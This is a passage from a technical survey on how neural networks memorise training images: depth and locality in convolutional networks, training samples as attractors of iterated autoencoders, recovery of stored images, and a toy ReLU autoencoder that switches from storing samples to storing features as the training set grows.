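To memorise one image x, a linear network has to become the projection onto x. The entry of the projection matrix linking pixels i and j is xᵢxⱼ/‖x‖², which is non-zero whenever both pixels are. But each layer of 3 × 3 filters carries information only one pixel further, and opposite corners of an s × s image are s − 1 steps apart, counting diagonal steps. With fewer than s − 1 layers, some entries of the network's matrix are zero whatever the weights, so the network cannot be the projection. A 32 × 32 image therefore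 needs at least 31 layers, however many filters each layer has.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that a single layer with one filter, trained on one image, learns a matrix of full rank s². The proof treats each position as a separate example, as the second theorem in *Identity Crisis* does.

By the same count, a network with 5 × 5 filters needs 14 layers for a 28 × 28 image. This is close to the 15 layers at which the networks trained on the image of a 7 began to resemble the constant map. Those networks had ReLUs, so the theorem does not apply to them, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

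The minimum depth is necessary but far from sufficient for memorisation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained linear networks on two random 3 × 3 images, for which the minimum is two layers. If a network memorises both images, its matrix has two eigenvalues of 1 and the other seven are near zero, while the identity has nine eigenvalues of 1. The table gives the third-largest eigenvalue, which is near zero for memorisation and 1 for the identity.

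| Layers | 1 filter per layer | 16 filters | 128 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Going from one filter to 128 in the eight-layer network raises the number of weights from 72 to 887,040 and hardly changes the result.

They also proposed a rule of thumb of s⁴/9 layers, rounded up. With one filter per layer, this gives a network as many weights as a fully connected layer. Networks of that depth memorised single images from 3 × 3 pixels (nine layers) to 7 × 7 pixels (267 layers). The rule fits these tests, but the reasoning behind it is weak, since the table shows that adding weights through extra filters barely helps. The tests also started from weights as close to zero as possible.

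### Downsampling in place of depth

For a 32 × 32 image, the rule gives about 116,500 layers, yet ordinary networks memorise such images easily. In 2018, Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed this to downsampling, in which a filter moves several pixels at a time, producing a smaller image. They trained two linear networks on one photograph of a frog. The first kept the image at full size throughout and learned roughly the identity function, apart from a possible change of sign. The second shrank the image to 4 × 4 and enlarged it again, and it returned the frog for every input, even after only ten training steps.

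Downsampling shortens the distance that information has to travel. If a network shrinks the image to a single position, every output can depend on every input, as in a fully connected network. If it shrinks the image to 4 × 4, the rule of thumb requires only 29 layers. A network built this way memorised a photograph of a dog, with one eigenvalue of 1 and all others below 0.00001.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a small downsampling network for 2 × 2 images and found weights with which it computes the identity exactly. When trained from ordinary random starting weights, the network still learned to return its training image rather than its input, so lost capacity does not fully explain the memorisation.

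The 2018 paper concluded that networks without downsampling do not memorise, but *Identity Crisis* found memorisation in 20-layer networks without it. The 2019 revision treats downsampling as a way for networks to memorise with fewer layers. The effect of downsampling also depends on the data. A linear downsampling network trained on ten photographs had ten eigenvalues between 0.89 and 1.04. With 2,000 photographs of dogs, its matrix had an effective rank of about 500, out of 3,072 dimensions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that, given enough realistic images, such a network learns a basis for the images instead of the identity, which is better for most purposes.

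### Later tests of depth and locality

These experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used small images and mostly plain networks. Depth can also hurt classification. In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020) trained networks with skip connections on 25,000 small photographs, at depths up to 100. All the networks fitted the training set, but as depth increased, the test error fell and then rose. They also proved that a linear, infinitely wide version with zero padding, when made extremely deep, compares images pixel by pixel and ignores the relations between pixels. Some depth is useful for classification, but copying an image needs only one filter with a 1 in the middle.

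The single-image problem recurred with diffusion models. *SinDiffusion* (2022) reports that a standard diffusion network trained on one photograph regenerates it, and attributes this to a field of view that covers the whole image. A network whose field of view covers only a patch learns the photograph's textures and shapes and can rearrange them into new pictures, but if the patches are too small, the pictures lose their overall structure. *SinFusion* (2022) describes the same failure and removes the layers that widen the field of view fastest: the downsampling and upsampling layers, and the attention layers, which let every part of an image draw on every other part.

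Two later papers find that locality also shapes the outputs of diffusion models trained on whole datasets. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) finds that image diffusion models share a local bias, and attributes much of their generalisation to denoising patches and combining the results. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) derives a formula for a denoiser restricted by locality and weight sharing. With only the patch size at each noise level fitted, the formula predicts individual outputs of small trained networks, including pictures far from any training image. This is stronger evidence than a general resemblance, because a wrong account of the mechanism would be unlikely to predict individual pictures correctly.

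Locality helps less when patches are large or the training set is small. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) shows this for images whose pixels take one of K values. A denoiser given the whole image compares it with whole training images, while one limited to a w × w window compares patches, of which there are only K^(w²). For black-and-white images, a 3 × 3 window has 512 possible patches, which a modest training set can cover. A 10 × 10 window has about 10³⁰, far too many to cover.

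Diffusion transformers, which rely on attention, have no such window built in. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) finds that they become local with enough training images, meaning that each part of the image draws mainly on itself and its neighbours. For small training sets, the paper proposes imposing that locality by restricting attention to a window.

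## Deep autoencoders that return training images when applied repeatedly

The 20-layer network in the previous section returned its one training digit for any input. A deep network trained on hundreds of images can memorise each of them in a similar way. If you keep feeding its output back in as input, you eventually get one of the training images, and the first input determines which.

### Fixed points, attractors and basins

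A fixed point of a map f is a point x with f(x) = x. An autoencoder that fits its training set exactly has a fixed point at every training sample. Some fixed points are attractors, meaning that nearby inputs converge to them when f is applied repeatedly. An attractor's basin is the set of all inputs that converge to it.

The map f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³ from the first section has training points −1 and 1. Starting from 0.5, its successive outputs are 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. The map has another fixed point at 0, but inputs near 0 move away from it. For example, 0.01 becomes 0.015, then 0.022. An input doesn't always go to the nearest attractor. Every starting point between 0 and √3 leads to 1, but 2 maps directly to −1.

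The slope of f, 1.5 − 1.5x², explains the difference. It is 0 at both training points, so small errors shrink there, and 1.5 at the origin, so they grow. In d dimensions, the slope becomes the Jacobian, the d × d matrix of derivatives of each output value with respect to each input value. A fixed point is an attractor if all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there have absolute value below 1, and it is not one if any has absolute value above 1.

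An eigenvalue of exactly 1 does not determine whether a training sample is an attractor. A linear autoencoder learns a projection with an eigenvalue of 1 in every direction within the span of the samples, so it fits them all but has no attractors.

### Five hundred photographs in one network

In their 2020 experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a fully connected network of depth 10 and width 1,024 on 500 ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, until the loss fell to 10⁻⁸ or below. They then computed the network's Jacobian at each photograph. All the eigenvalues were below 1 in magnitude, so all 500 photographs were attractors.

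They also damaged the photographs with random noise or coloured squares and applied the network repeatedly. Even with half the image damaged, this restored the original far more often than chance. In the failures they illustrate, the process ended at a different but similar training photograph. The recovery rates were close to those of a much simpler method, which picks the training photograph nearest to the damaged one.

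A search for other attractors started from 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 images of random noise. Every run ended at a training photograph, though the search could have missed attractors with very small basins. Smaller networks trained on 100 images had attractors that matched no training image, so the result isn't general.

The network from the first section that seemed to copy unseen digits also stored all 2,000 MNIST digits it was trained on. Its average error on the 58,000 digits left out was only 0.0135 after one pass. A third network stored 1,000 black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs. Convolutional networks generally stored their training images when each hidden unit's field of view covered the whole image, which fits the depth results of the previous section.

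### Depth, width and the optimiser

Larger networks store more training samples as attractors, even though they can fit the same samples in more ways and so could behave more arbitrarily between them. The table shows how many of 100 MNIST digits became attractors in fully connected networks.

| Hidden layers | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
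| 11 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 21 | 56 | 68 | 75 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2019 that, in networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, increasing either width or depth raised the share of training samples recovered. A 14-layer network trained on 20 digits turned arbitrary images into a training digit in a single pass. They call attractors this strong "superattractors".

Another experiment used a training set with known structure, 100 points from a rolled-up sheet of intrinsic dimension 2 in three-dimensional space. After 1,111 passes through the autoencoder, most of 1,000 starting points had reached one of the 100 training points, so repeated passes recovered the individual samples rather than the whole sheet.

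The number of images a network stores also depends heavily on the optimiser. In the 2020 experiments, one architecture with 11 hidden layers stored 10 of 100 photographs when trained with plain gradient descent, 30 with Adam and all 100 with RMSprop. Adam and RMSprop both adapt the step size for each weight. All three runs reached a loss of 10⁻⁵, so networks with the same training loss can store very different numbers of images.

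Smaller starting weights usually gave more attractors, as the linear theory would suggest. Widening the range of the starting weights from ±0.01 to ±0.15 cut the number of attractors from 78 to 13 for one activation function, but raised it from 26 to 100 for another, cos x − x.

A network with one hidden layer can store 100 digit images, despite the zeros in the first row of the table. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained such a network, 512 units wide, to turn each image into the next one in a loop, and repeated passes recovered all 100. Errors only have to shrink over the whole loop, so some steps can enlarge them if others shrink them by more. The same method stored 389 frames of the cartoon *Steamboat Willie*.

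### Why training produces attractors

Fitting a sample exactly does not make it an attractor. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer and a single training sample x of length 1. They assume that the weights start out aligned with x and equal across hidden units, which training preserves. The Jacobian at x then has only one nonzero eigenvalue,

vφ′(v)/φ(v),

where φ is the activation function and v is the input that each hidden unit receives when the network is given x.

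For two sigmoid units whose weights start at 1, training ends with v = 0.929 and an eigenvalue of 0.263, so x is an attractor. A network with v = −2 and larger output weights would fit x equally well, but its eigenvalue has magnitude 1.76, so nearby inputs would move away from x. Infinitely many such solutions exist, so whether x is an attractor depends on which solution training finds.

For larger training sets, Radhakrishnan and colleagues offer a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks. As the hidden layer grows infinitely wide, every training sample becomes an attractor, under three assumptions:

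- Training changes only the output weights, which start at zero.
- The input weights and biases are independent random numbers with mean zero and finite variance.
- The hidden layer's responses to any two training samples are at right angles to each other.

The Jacobian at a sample x then has a single nonzero eigenvalue, ‖x‖²/(‖x‖² + 1). For the sample (1, 2, 2) this is 0.9, so each pass removes a tenth of any small error in the sample's length. For a sample of squared length 100 it is about 0.99, and halving the error takes about 70 passes. The 1 in the denominator comes from the biases. Without them, doubling the input to a ReLU network doubles the output, so every positive multiple of x would be a fixed point, as in the linear case.

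The third assumption, that the hidden layer's responses to different samples are at right angles, is a serious restriction. ReLU outputs are never negative, so two responses can be at right angles only if no hidden unit is active for both samples. With Gaussian weights, a very wide layer is certain to contain units with a positive bias and small weights, which are active for both. Taken literally, the theorem therefore covers only a single sample. It still suggests that the hidden layer has to keep the samples apart for attractors to form.

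### When sigmoid networks fail to store their samples

*Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020) studies when sigmoid networks keep samples apart. It analyses the limit of infinitely wide layers, where each weight barely changes during training and the trained network has an explicit formula.

Jiang and Pehlevan argue that, with one training sample, the Jacobian of a deep network stays close to its value before training. The Jacobian's norm, which bounds its eigenvalues, is about 1/2 for two layers, and their bound on the norm shrinks by a factor of 4 with each further layer. The sample therefore becomes an attractor, and the network is nearly constant around it. They suggest that this explains the constant maps that Zhang and colleagues found in fully connected networks.

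With several samples, the outcome in a two-layer network depends on their length, which Jiang and Pehlevan assume is the same for all samples. Short samples keep the sigmoids' inputs near zero, where the sigmoid is almost the straight line x/4 + 1/2, so the whole network is close to a linear map plus a constant. If such a map fixes two points, it fixes the line through them, and if it fixes n independent samples, it fixes the (n − 1)-dimensional flat surface through them. The Jacobian therefore has n − 1 eigenvalues of 1, and the samples need not be attractors. In simulations with ten-dimensional inputs, 10%, 40% and 70% of the eigenvalues were close to 1 for 2, 5 and 8 samples, as predicted.

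Training samples with large norms push the sigmoids into the flat parts of their curve. Each sample then affects the trained network almost independently of the others, and the largest eigenvalue falls towards 1/2. Simulations with 5 to 40 samples in 32 dimensions confirmed this. Samples with larger norms also had larger basins of attraction, in these simulations and on rescaled MNIST digits.

Ordinary images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, have a length of at most √d, which is below this transition. Jiang and Pehlevan's conditions for eigenvalues of 1 hold with high probability for lengths below 2√d, provided the straight-line approximation is accurate. So a wide two-layer sigmoid network may fail to store such images unless one rescales them first.

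### Memorisation without overfitting

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that a network can memorise without overfitting. For any training set and any ε > 0, there is a two-layer ReLU network with (n + 1)d hidden units for which every training sample is an attractor and the expected reconstruction error is below ε.

In one dimension, the construction follows the line f(x) = x very closely but crosses it at each sample with a slope slightly below 1. Suppose the samples are 0.2 and 0.6 and the error may be at most 0.001. The slope within 0.1 of each sample is then 0.99. One pass changes an input of 0.25 only to 0.2495, but 500 passes bring it to 0.2003. A smaller permitted error brings the slope closer to 1 and slows convergence. For images, the construction applies a separate function of this kind to each pixel.

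The theorem shows that such a network exists, but not that training would find it. The constructed network would also be poor at recalling training images. It treats each pixel separately, so any image made by combining pixels from different training images, each kept in its original position, is also an attractor. If two training images differ in all 784 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ attractors, and only two of them are training images. Repeated passes would nearly always end at a mixture of the two.

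Some evidence suggests that trained networks can memorise training images and still have low test error. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on 50,000 MNIST digits. Its mean squared error was 0.00117 on the training set and 0.00159 on the test set, yet applying it repeatedly to some test digits produced training digits. They show example images of this but give no recovery rate. The training loss was also about 100,000 times the 10⁻⁸ used for the 500 photographs, so the fixed points could only be close to the training digits.

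As in the linear case, stopping early did not prevent memorisation in one of their convolutional networks, which had superattractors throughout training.

Because the identity map has zero test error, Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest in the 2020 paper that a network could instead count as generalising if it restores damaged training images. But a program that looked up the nearest training image would also do well, so this test is a better measure of memory than of generalisation to new images.

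### Recovering images that repeated passes miss

Applying an autoencoder repeatedly can fail to recover an image it has stored. A badly damaged image may lie in the wrong basin of attraction, and later outputs need not match the pixels that were still intact. In *How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders?*, Abitbul and Dar (2023) address this by treating recovery as an inverse problem, inferring the original image from the damaged one. They look for an image that agrees with the intact pixels and is likely under the trained autoencoder, without knowing in advance which pixels are missing.

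The method alternates between estimating the image and estimating which pixels are missing. To estimate the image, it repeatedly pulls the current guess towards the observed values at the pixels currently marked as intact, passes the result through the autoencoder, and corrects for the difference between the two. It then marks a pixel as missing if the new guess is negative or more than twice the observed value. Damage sets pixels to zero, so a bright guess at a dark pixel suggests that the pixel is missing.

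Abitbul and Dar tested the method on a U-Net, a convolutional network with downsampling and skip connections, trained on 50 photographs of house numbers to a loss of 10⁻⁸. They counted an image as recovered only if its mean squared error was below 10⁻⁷. For one pattern of damage, the method recovered 78% of the training images, while plain repeated passes recovered 4%. A diffusion-based method for filling in missing pixels recovered none, even though they told it which pixels were missing.

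Their own method recovered none of the images from outside the training set this accurately. This control shows that the method was not simply good at filling in pictures.

They also trained networks on larger datasets to a loss of only 10⁻⁴, and counted any error below 5 × 10⁻⁴ as approximate recovery. The table gives the range over three patterns of damage.

| Network and training set | Repeated passes | Missing pixels unknown | Missing pixels known |
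|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 25,000 Tiny ImageNet images | 1–8% | 45–57% | 76–84% |
| U-Net, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 1–10% | 23–76% | 29–86% |

These results are weaker evidence of memorisation, because the control on unseen images used the networks trained to 10⁻⁸, and a network trained on 25,000 pictures may have learned something about filling gaps in general. Still, other methods can clearly extract more from an autoencoder than repeated passes do. Every method Abitbul and Dar tried failed when the training loss was high enough, but a better method might succeed there, so a failed recovery does not prove that the network has stored nothing.

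### Attractors in the code

One can also iterate in code space by repeatedly decoding a code and encoding the result. This finds the same fixed points, because if decoding and re-encoding leaves a code unchanged, then encoding and decoding leaves the corresponding image unchanged. The Jacobians of the two maps at these points also have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* to compare autoencoders that memorise with ones that generalise.

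One study trained 30 convolutional autoencoders on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR, with code widths from 2 to 512. It measured memorisation by the cosine similarity between each decoded attractor and the closest training image. Similarity and test error were both high for code widths of 2 to 16. Both fell at larger widths, and the decoded attractors varied in more directions.

Fumero and colleagues call the narrow networks memorising but stress that they underfit, because the bottleneck is too tight to reconstruct the data well. A large network that stores 500 photographs exactly is a very different case, but cosine similarity cannot separate the two, because a blurred, typical 7 closely resembles some training digit even if the network has stored no particular 7. Also comparing each attractor with the closest unseen image would help to tell a stored sample from a typical one.

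The same problem affects their results over the course of training. An MNIST autoencoder with a code of width 128 started with a single attractor. During training, the number of attractors rose, while the similarity and test error fell. They describe this as a transition from memorisation to generalisation, but a network with one attractor cannot have stored thousands of digits as separate attractors. More plausibly, the network first learned a typical digit and later how digits vary.

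Their experiment with training set size is closer to the low-sample regime. With the code width fixed at 128, autoencoders trained on fewer images had attractors more similar to their training images on all three datasets. This agrees with the other evidence that small training sets favour memorisation.

Fumero and colleagues also relate attractors to test error. For a new image x, let p be the decoded version of the attractor nearest to its code, let q be the distance between that attractor and the code, and let L limit how fast the decoder's output can change. Then the squared reconstruction error is at most

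2‖x − p‖² + 2L²q².

They state the bound without the factors of 2, but the proof needs them because the two differences it adds can point in the same direction. The bound is small if the attractors cover the codes densely and decode to good likenesses of new images. It does not imply that a network with few attractors generalises badly. The construction that follows the identity line has almost no reconstruction error, even on new images far from its attractors.

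Attractors of large pretrained models look much less like stored samples. Fumero and colleagues started from random noise and computed 4,096 attractors of the autoencoder used in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The decoded attractors showed textures and geometric patterns rather than recognisable pictures. Combinations of a few attractors reconstructed images from six datasets better than combinations of the same number of random codes. Random codes are an easy baseline to beat, so this result shows that the attractors carry some information about images, but not that they are an especially good way to extract it.

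The path that a code takes towards an attractor can help to detect unfamiliar inputs. One test, on a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet, used the average distance between this path and the attractors reached from 2,000 training images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, this method wrongly accepted 26–30% of images from four other datasets, compared with 92–99% when the threshold was applied to reconstruction error instead. The test does not show whether the codes of a network that memorises are useful for classification.

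*Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) applies autoencoders repeatedly to states of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. The most strongly magnetised states barely change, which suggests a stable fixed point there. Since strong magnetisation is a general feature of the Ising model, this attractor, too, may reflect what the network has learned about the data as a whole rather than a stored sample.

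*Randomly initialized autoencoders* (2026) studies how the random starting weights determine whether fixed points exist, whether they are stable and how large their basins are. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the search for attractors to image generators by repeatedly adding noise to an image and removing it. The amount of noise is limited because the full amount would erase the starting image.

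## A small ReLU autoencoder that stores either samples or features

Applying an autoencoder repeatedly can show that it has stored a training image, but not how its code represents that image. Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic studied this representation in an autoencoder whose code has only two numbers, so each code is a point in the plane. Their network maps each sample to its own point when there are few training samples, but when there are many, it uses the plane to represent only a handful of the features that make up the samples.

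### Ten thousand rare features

Each input is a list of d = 10,000 numbers, called features. A feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a sample has about ten nonzero features. Henighan and colleagues rescale each sample to length 1. Two samples share a nonzero feature about 1% of the time, so nearly all pairs are at right angles.

The encoder multiplies the input by a k × d matrix W, and the decoder reuses the same weights:

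h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here h is the code and b is a list of 10,000 biases. In the main experiments k = 2, so column i of W is the point in the plane that represents feature i. Training ran for 50,000 steps with weak weight decay, and every step used the whole training set.

A linear autoencoder with k = 2 can keep only two directions of the input. The ReLU lets a network represent more features than its code has dimensions, which is called superposition. Suppose two features share a one-dimensional code, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. The input (0.5, 0) has the code 0.5. The decoder computes 0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, so the output matches the input exactly. The same is true for the input (0, 0.5). The method fails when both features are present. For example, (0.5, 0.3) has the code 0.2 and comes out as (0.2, 0). But if each feature is independently present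 in one sample in a thousand, both are present in only one in a million.

Sparsity therefore allows superposition with little reconstruction error, provided that the decoder is nonlinear. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares decoders for two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half of each feature's variance.

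### Few samples form a polygon

When n is far below d, the columns of W appear scattered without a pattern, but the codes of the training samples lie at the corners of a regular polygon, one at each corner.

To see how this can work, suppose that all the samples are at right angles. No two of them then share a feature, so each feature belongs to one sample. The decoder has to switch on a sample's features when the code is at that sample's corner, and keep them off at every other corner. The signal for those features is strongest at the right corner and slightly weaker at the two corners next to it. The biases can subtract just enough to silence the neighbours, but what remains at the right corner must still reproduce the sample. If the corners are at distance R from the centre, this requires

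R² ≥ 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)).

The smallest possible R is 1.2 for 5 samples, 6.8 for 30 and 22.5 for 100. Two numbers can therefore store any number of such samples if numerical precision is unlimited. In the trained networks, the codes stopped growing at about 30 samples, so the networks could fit much larger training sets only approximately. These networks would not count as memorising by the interpolation criterion, although each sample still has its own place on the polygon.

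Henighan and colleagues instead measure how much of the code each sample has to itself. The dimensionality of sample i is

D(xᵢ) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²,

where ĥᵢ is the code hᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all training samples, including i. Two samples with codes at right angles have a dimensionality of 1 each. If their codes have equal length and point in opposite directions, they share one dimension and have ½ each. At the corners of a regular polygon, every sample has 2/n. Putting the columns of W in place of the codes gives the dimensionality of each feature. For small training sets, the samples had the predicted 2/n and the features had very little.

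### Many samples leave a pentagon of features

With about 5,000 samples or more, the pattern reverses. Five columns of W become large and form a pentagon, while the other 9,995 stay small. The sample codes also form a pentagon, because hardly any sample contains more than one of the five features.

In a perfect pentagon each feature would have a dimensionality of 2/5, but the measured values are clearly lower. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the thousands of small columns, each of which adds a little to the sum in the denominator. This is plausible, because columns only 2% as long as the pentagon's would be enough to halve the value.

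The network drops most features even though all of them are equally common and equally important. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, explain why, using nearly the same network with unlimited data. Ignoring a feature adds error because the network never reproduces it, while representing it adds error through interference with the others. In a narrow code the error from interference is larger, so the network represents some features and drops the rest. It represents them all only above a critical width, which grows in proportion to a·log(d/a), where a is the average number of features present in a sample and d is the total number of features. For ten features out of 10,000 the formula gives about 70, up to a constant factor, so a width of 2 is far too small.

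The pentagon counts as generalisation because its features also occur in new samples, but it hardly improves the reconstruction. A network that always output zero would have a loss of 1, since every sample has length 1. The five features account for an average of 0.05% of a sample's squared length, so reproducing them perfectly would lower the loss only to 0.9995. The code is nearly useless as a description of the input because 99.5% of samples contain none of the five features. The experiment is good evidence about what a network stores, but not about whether generalising gives a useful code.

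### The peak in between

Between roughly 700 and 5,000 samples, neither the samples nor the features form a clean shape. The test loss, averaged over four random training sets of each size, rises to a peak in this range and then falls. This is double descent as the training set grows.

Noise in the data can also cause such a peak, but here the input and the target are identical. Henighan and colleagues attribute the peak to compression. They argue that the unavoidable error from encoding 10,000 features in two numbers acts as noise.

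The peak also appears at code widths other than two. In experiments that varied both code width and training set size, more data raised the test loss in some regions, and a wider code raised it in others. The result also depended on weight decay and training length.

### Two replications

Two outside researchers tried the experiment before publication, and their results appear alongside the paper. Adam Jermyn followed the paper's description as closely as possible and found the same three ranges, but at different training set sizes.

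| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Samples stop forming a clean polygon | n ≈ 700 | n ≈ 100 |
| Features take over | n ≈ 5,000 | n ≈ 20,000 |
| Average appearances of each feature at that point | 5 | 20 |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

A test loss of 1.01 is 1% worse than always outputting zero, whereas a loss of 5,000 means the errors are typically about 70 times as long as the inputs. Jermyn repeated the runs and got the same differences each time, but did not find the cause. Henighan and colleagues suspected an unnoticed difference in the training settings.

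Incomplete training is one possible explanation, because sparse data can make these networks slow to train. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a case with 20 features and a code of width 20, where every feature could have its own dimension. At 99% sparsity, 82% of the features still appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. The height and position of the peak may be just as sensitive to details of training, so only its existence seems well established.

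Marius Hobbhahn changed the data as well, using a tenth as many features (1,000) and making each ten times as common (one sample in a hundred). The polygons, the pentagon and the peak all appeared again, with training sets about a tenth the size. Hobbhahn also found double descent with other loss functions and with a ReLU added between the encoder and the decoder.

### What sets the threshold

Jermyn trained networks with different amounts of weight decay, and the threshold for switching from samples to features did not move. This counts against the idea that weight decay causes the switch by penalising the large weights the polygon needs. The polygon's corners must move outwards as n grows, which takes larger weights, so stronger weight decay should make the switch happen at a smaller n.

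The alternative is that the network must see a feature several times, in different combinations, to tell it apart from the features that appear with it. The threshold should then depend on the feature's average number of appearances, n times its frequency. Jermyn tested this on data with very different sparsities. In each case the network switched from storing samples to storing features after roughly ten appearances, which means 10,000 samples here and 10/0.01 = 1,000 in Hobbhahn's setting.

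The rule is only approximate, since the threshold it predicts, 10,000 samples, is twice the one in the original experiment and half the one in Jermyn's replication. Hobbhahn's result fits the rule but adds little support, because samples in both settings contain ten features on average. Ten appearances per feature therefore equals one sample per input dimension, and either rule would predict the tenfold shift. The runs at different sparsities are a better test of whether feature frequency matters.

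It is also unclear why the number should be ten. In principle, two appearances are nearly always enough to identify a feature, because the two samples have only about a 1% chance of sharing another one. However, ten is an average over all the features, and the network stores only five. When the average is ten, the five most common of 10,000 features will each have appeared about 22 times or more by chance. If the network tends to store those, its stored features have each appeared far more than ten times.

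Theory doesn't settle the question yet. Guo and colleagues minimise the average loss over all possible data, and *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) likewise assumes enough samples to do so. Neither analysis can give a threshold in n. Two other papers do count samples:

- *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which have a wide code with only a few active entries and which researchers use to find features inside other networks. If each sample involves one of N directions, it takes on the order of N log N samples to see every direction at least once. The same reasoning for Henighan's data gives about 9,200 samples, or 9.2 appearances per feature. The match with ten is probably a coincidence, because a network that stores five features has no need to see all 10,000.
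- *Position* (2025) describes a solvable model that learns a skill from a single example, provided that it has room for the skill. The skills never occur together and the model starts with a function for each, so it has nothing to disentangle. This fits the idea that the toy autoencoder needs more appearances because its features arrive in mixtures.

Jermyn's own results also suggest that frequency is not the only factor. For wider codes, the thresholds lined up less closely, and the dimensionality of the stored features fell again as the training set grew further.

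Weight decay does not move the threshold, but it can change how many features a network represents. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a similar network on fresh data at every step. With strong weight decay, the network represented roughly as many features as its code had dimensions. With very weak or negative weight decay, which pushes the columns of W towards length 1, it represented nearly all the features.

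Their features also differed in frequency, as words do, and the network tended to represent the common ones first. If the rule of ten appearances carried over to such data, the threshold would depend on how common each feature is. A feature present in 1 in 100 samples would need 1,000 samples, and a feature present in 1 in 100,000 would need a million. A network could then generalise on common features while still memorising the samples that contain rare ones.

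### A repeated sample takes the place of a feature

One network can store both samples and features, even when the features are equally common. Jermyn showed this by repeating individual samples in the training set. Two or three copies made no visible difference, but with more copies the network learned both. In one run with n = 30,000, a sample that appeared five times took one corner of the pentagon, leaving room for only four features.

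A rough count suggests why five copies of a sample can be enough for the autoencoder to store it. In 30,000 samples, a typical feature appears 30 times and carries about a tenth of a sample's squared length each time, for a total of 3. Five copies of one sample total 5, so storing that sample removes more training error than storing a typical feature, while two copies total only 2. Zhang and colleagues find a similar mixture in denoising autoencoders trained on unbalanced data.

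A stored sample is visible in a two-dimensional code, but in a wide code its direction could easily be mistaken for an unusual combination of ordinary features, and it would barely change the average test loss.

### Evidence from larger models

Some larger models go through the same stages as the training set grows. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* trains diffusion models on text and measures perplexity, where lower means better prediction. Perplexity is very low while the models memorise, rises as the training set grows, and falls again once they generalise. The models also become worse at restoring damaged training sequences over this range, which suggests that the basins of attraction around those sequences shrink.

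In language models, the peak in test loss seems to depend on storage capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) first trained small models on random strings, which can only be memorised. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, test loss rose as the information in the training set approached this capacity, and fell rapidly once the information exceeded it. This may be because a full model can no longer store samples separately and has to use what they have in common.

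A capacity limit might also explain the toy results. When every feature is ten times as common, specifying which features are present in a sample takes about seven times as many bits, so each sample is harder to store. A limit on total bits would therefore move the threshold by nearly the same factor as a requirement that each feature appear a fixed number of times. The weight decay test does not rule out a capacity limit, since the number of bits a network can store need not depend on the size of its weights. Varying the feature frequency over a much wider range, or varying the code width at a fixed frequency, would better distinguish the two explanations.

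Direct evidence that larger networks switch from storing samples to storing features is mixed. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a small network holds in superposition as it learns to add two numbers modulo 53. The estimate is high while the network memorises the answers and drops sharply when the network learns the rule. This resembles the move from polygon to pentagon, though it happens during training on a fixed dataset.

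Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, adapted both dimensionality measures to deeper ReLU networks trained to compute known functions, with less encouraging results. They compared networks given correct labels with networks given shuffled ones. A network can only memorise shuffled labels, so the dimensionality of the samples ought to reveal the difference, but it did not. Feature dimensionality showed some differences, but it predicted test error poorly and changed with the scale of the network's output. The measures clearly show memorisation in an autoencoder with a two-number code, but they do not yet carry over to deeper networks. Göring and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to extend them beyond autoencoders, so a better version might work.

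Larger models may also combine memorised and general knowledge differently. In the toy model, a stored sample displaces a feature because the code has so little room. *Reason to Rote* (2025) finds that language models that have memorised wrong labels in reasoning tasks still carry out the general computation. The parts that do this appear to be a subset of the parts that recall the wrong labels, so in these models the memorised answers build on general knowledge instead of replacing it.

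A low reconstruction error is also weak evidence that a network has found stable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders trained on varying amounts of language model activations. Reconstruction error levels off with much less data than researchers normally use, but the features become more reproducible across training runs as the amount of data grows.

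## Autoencoders trained on noisy data and the effect of model size

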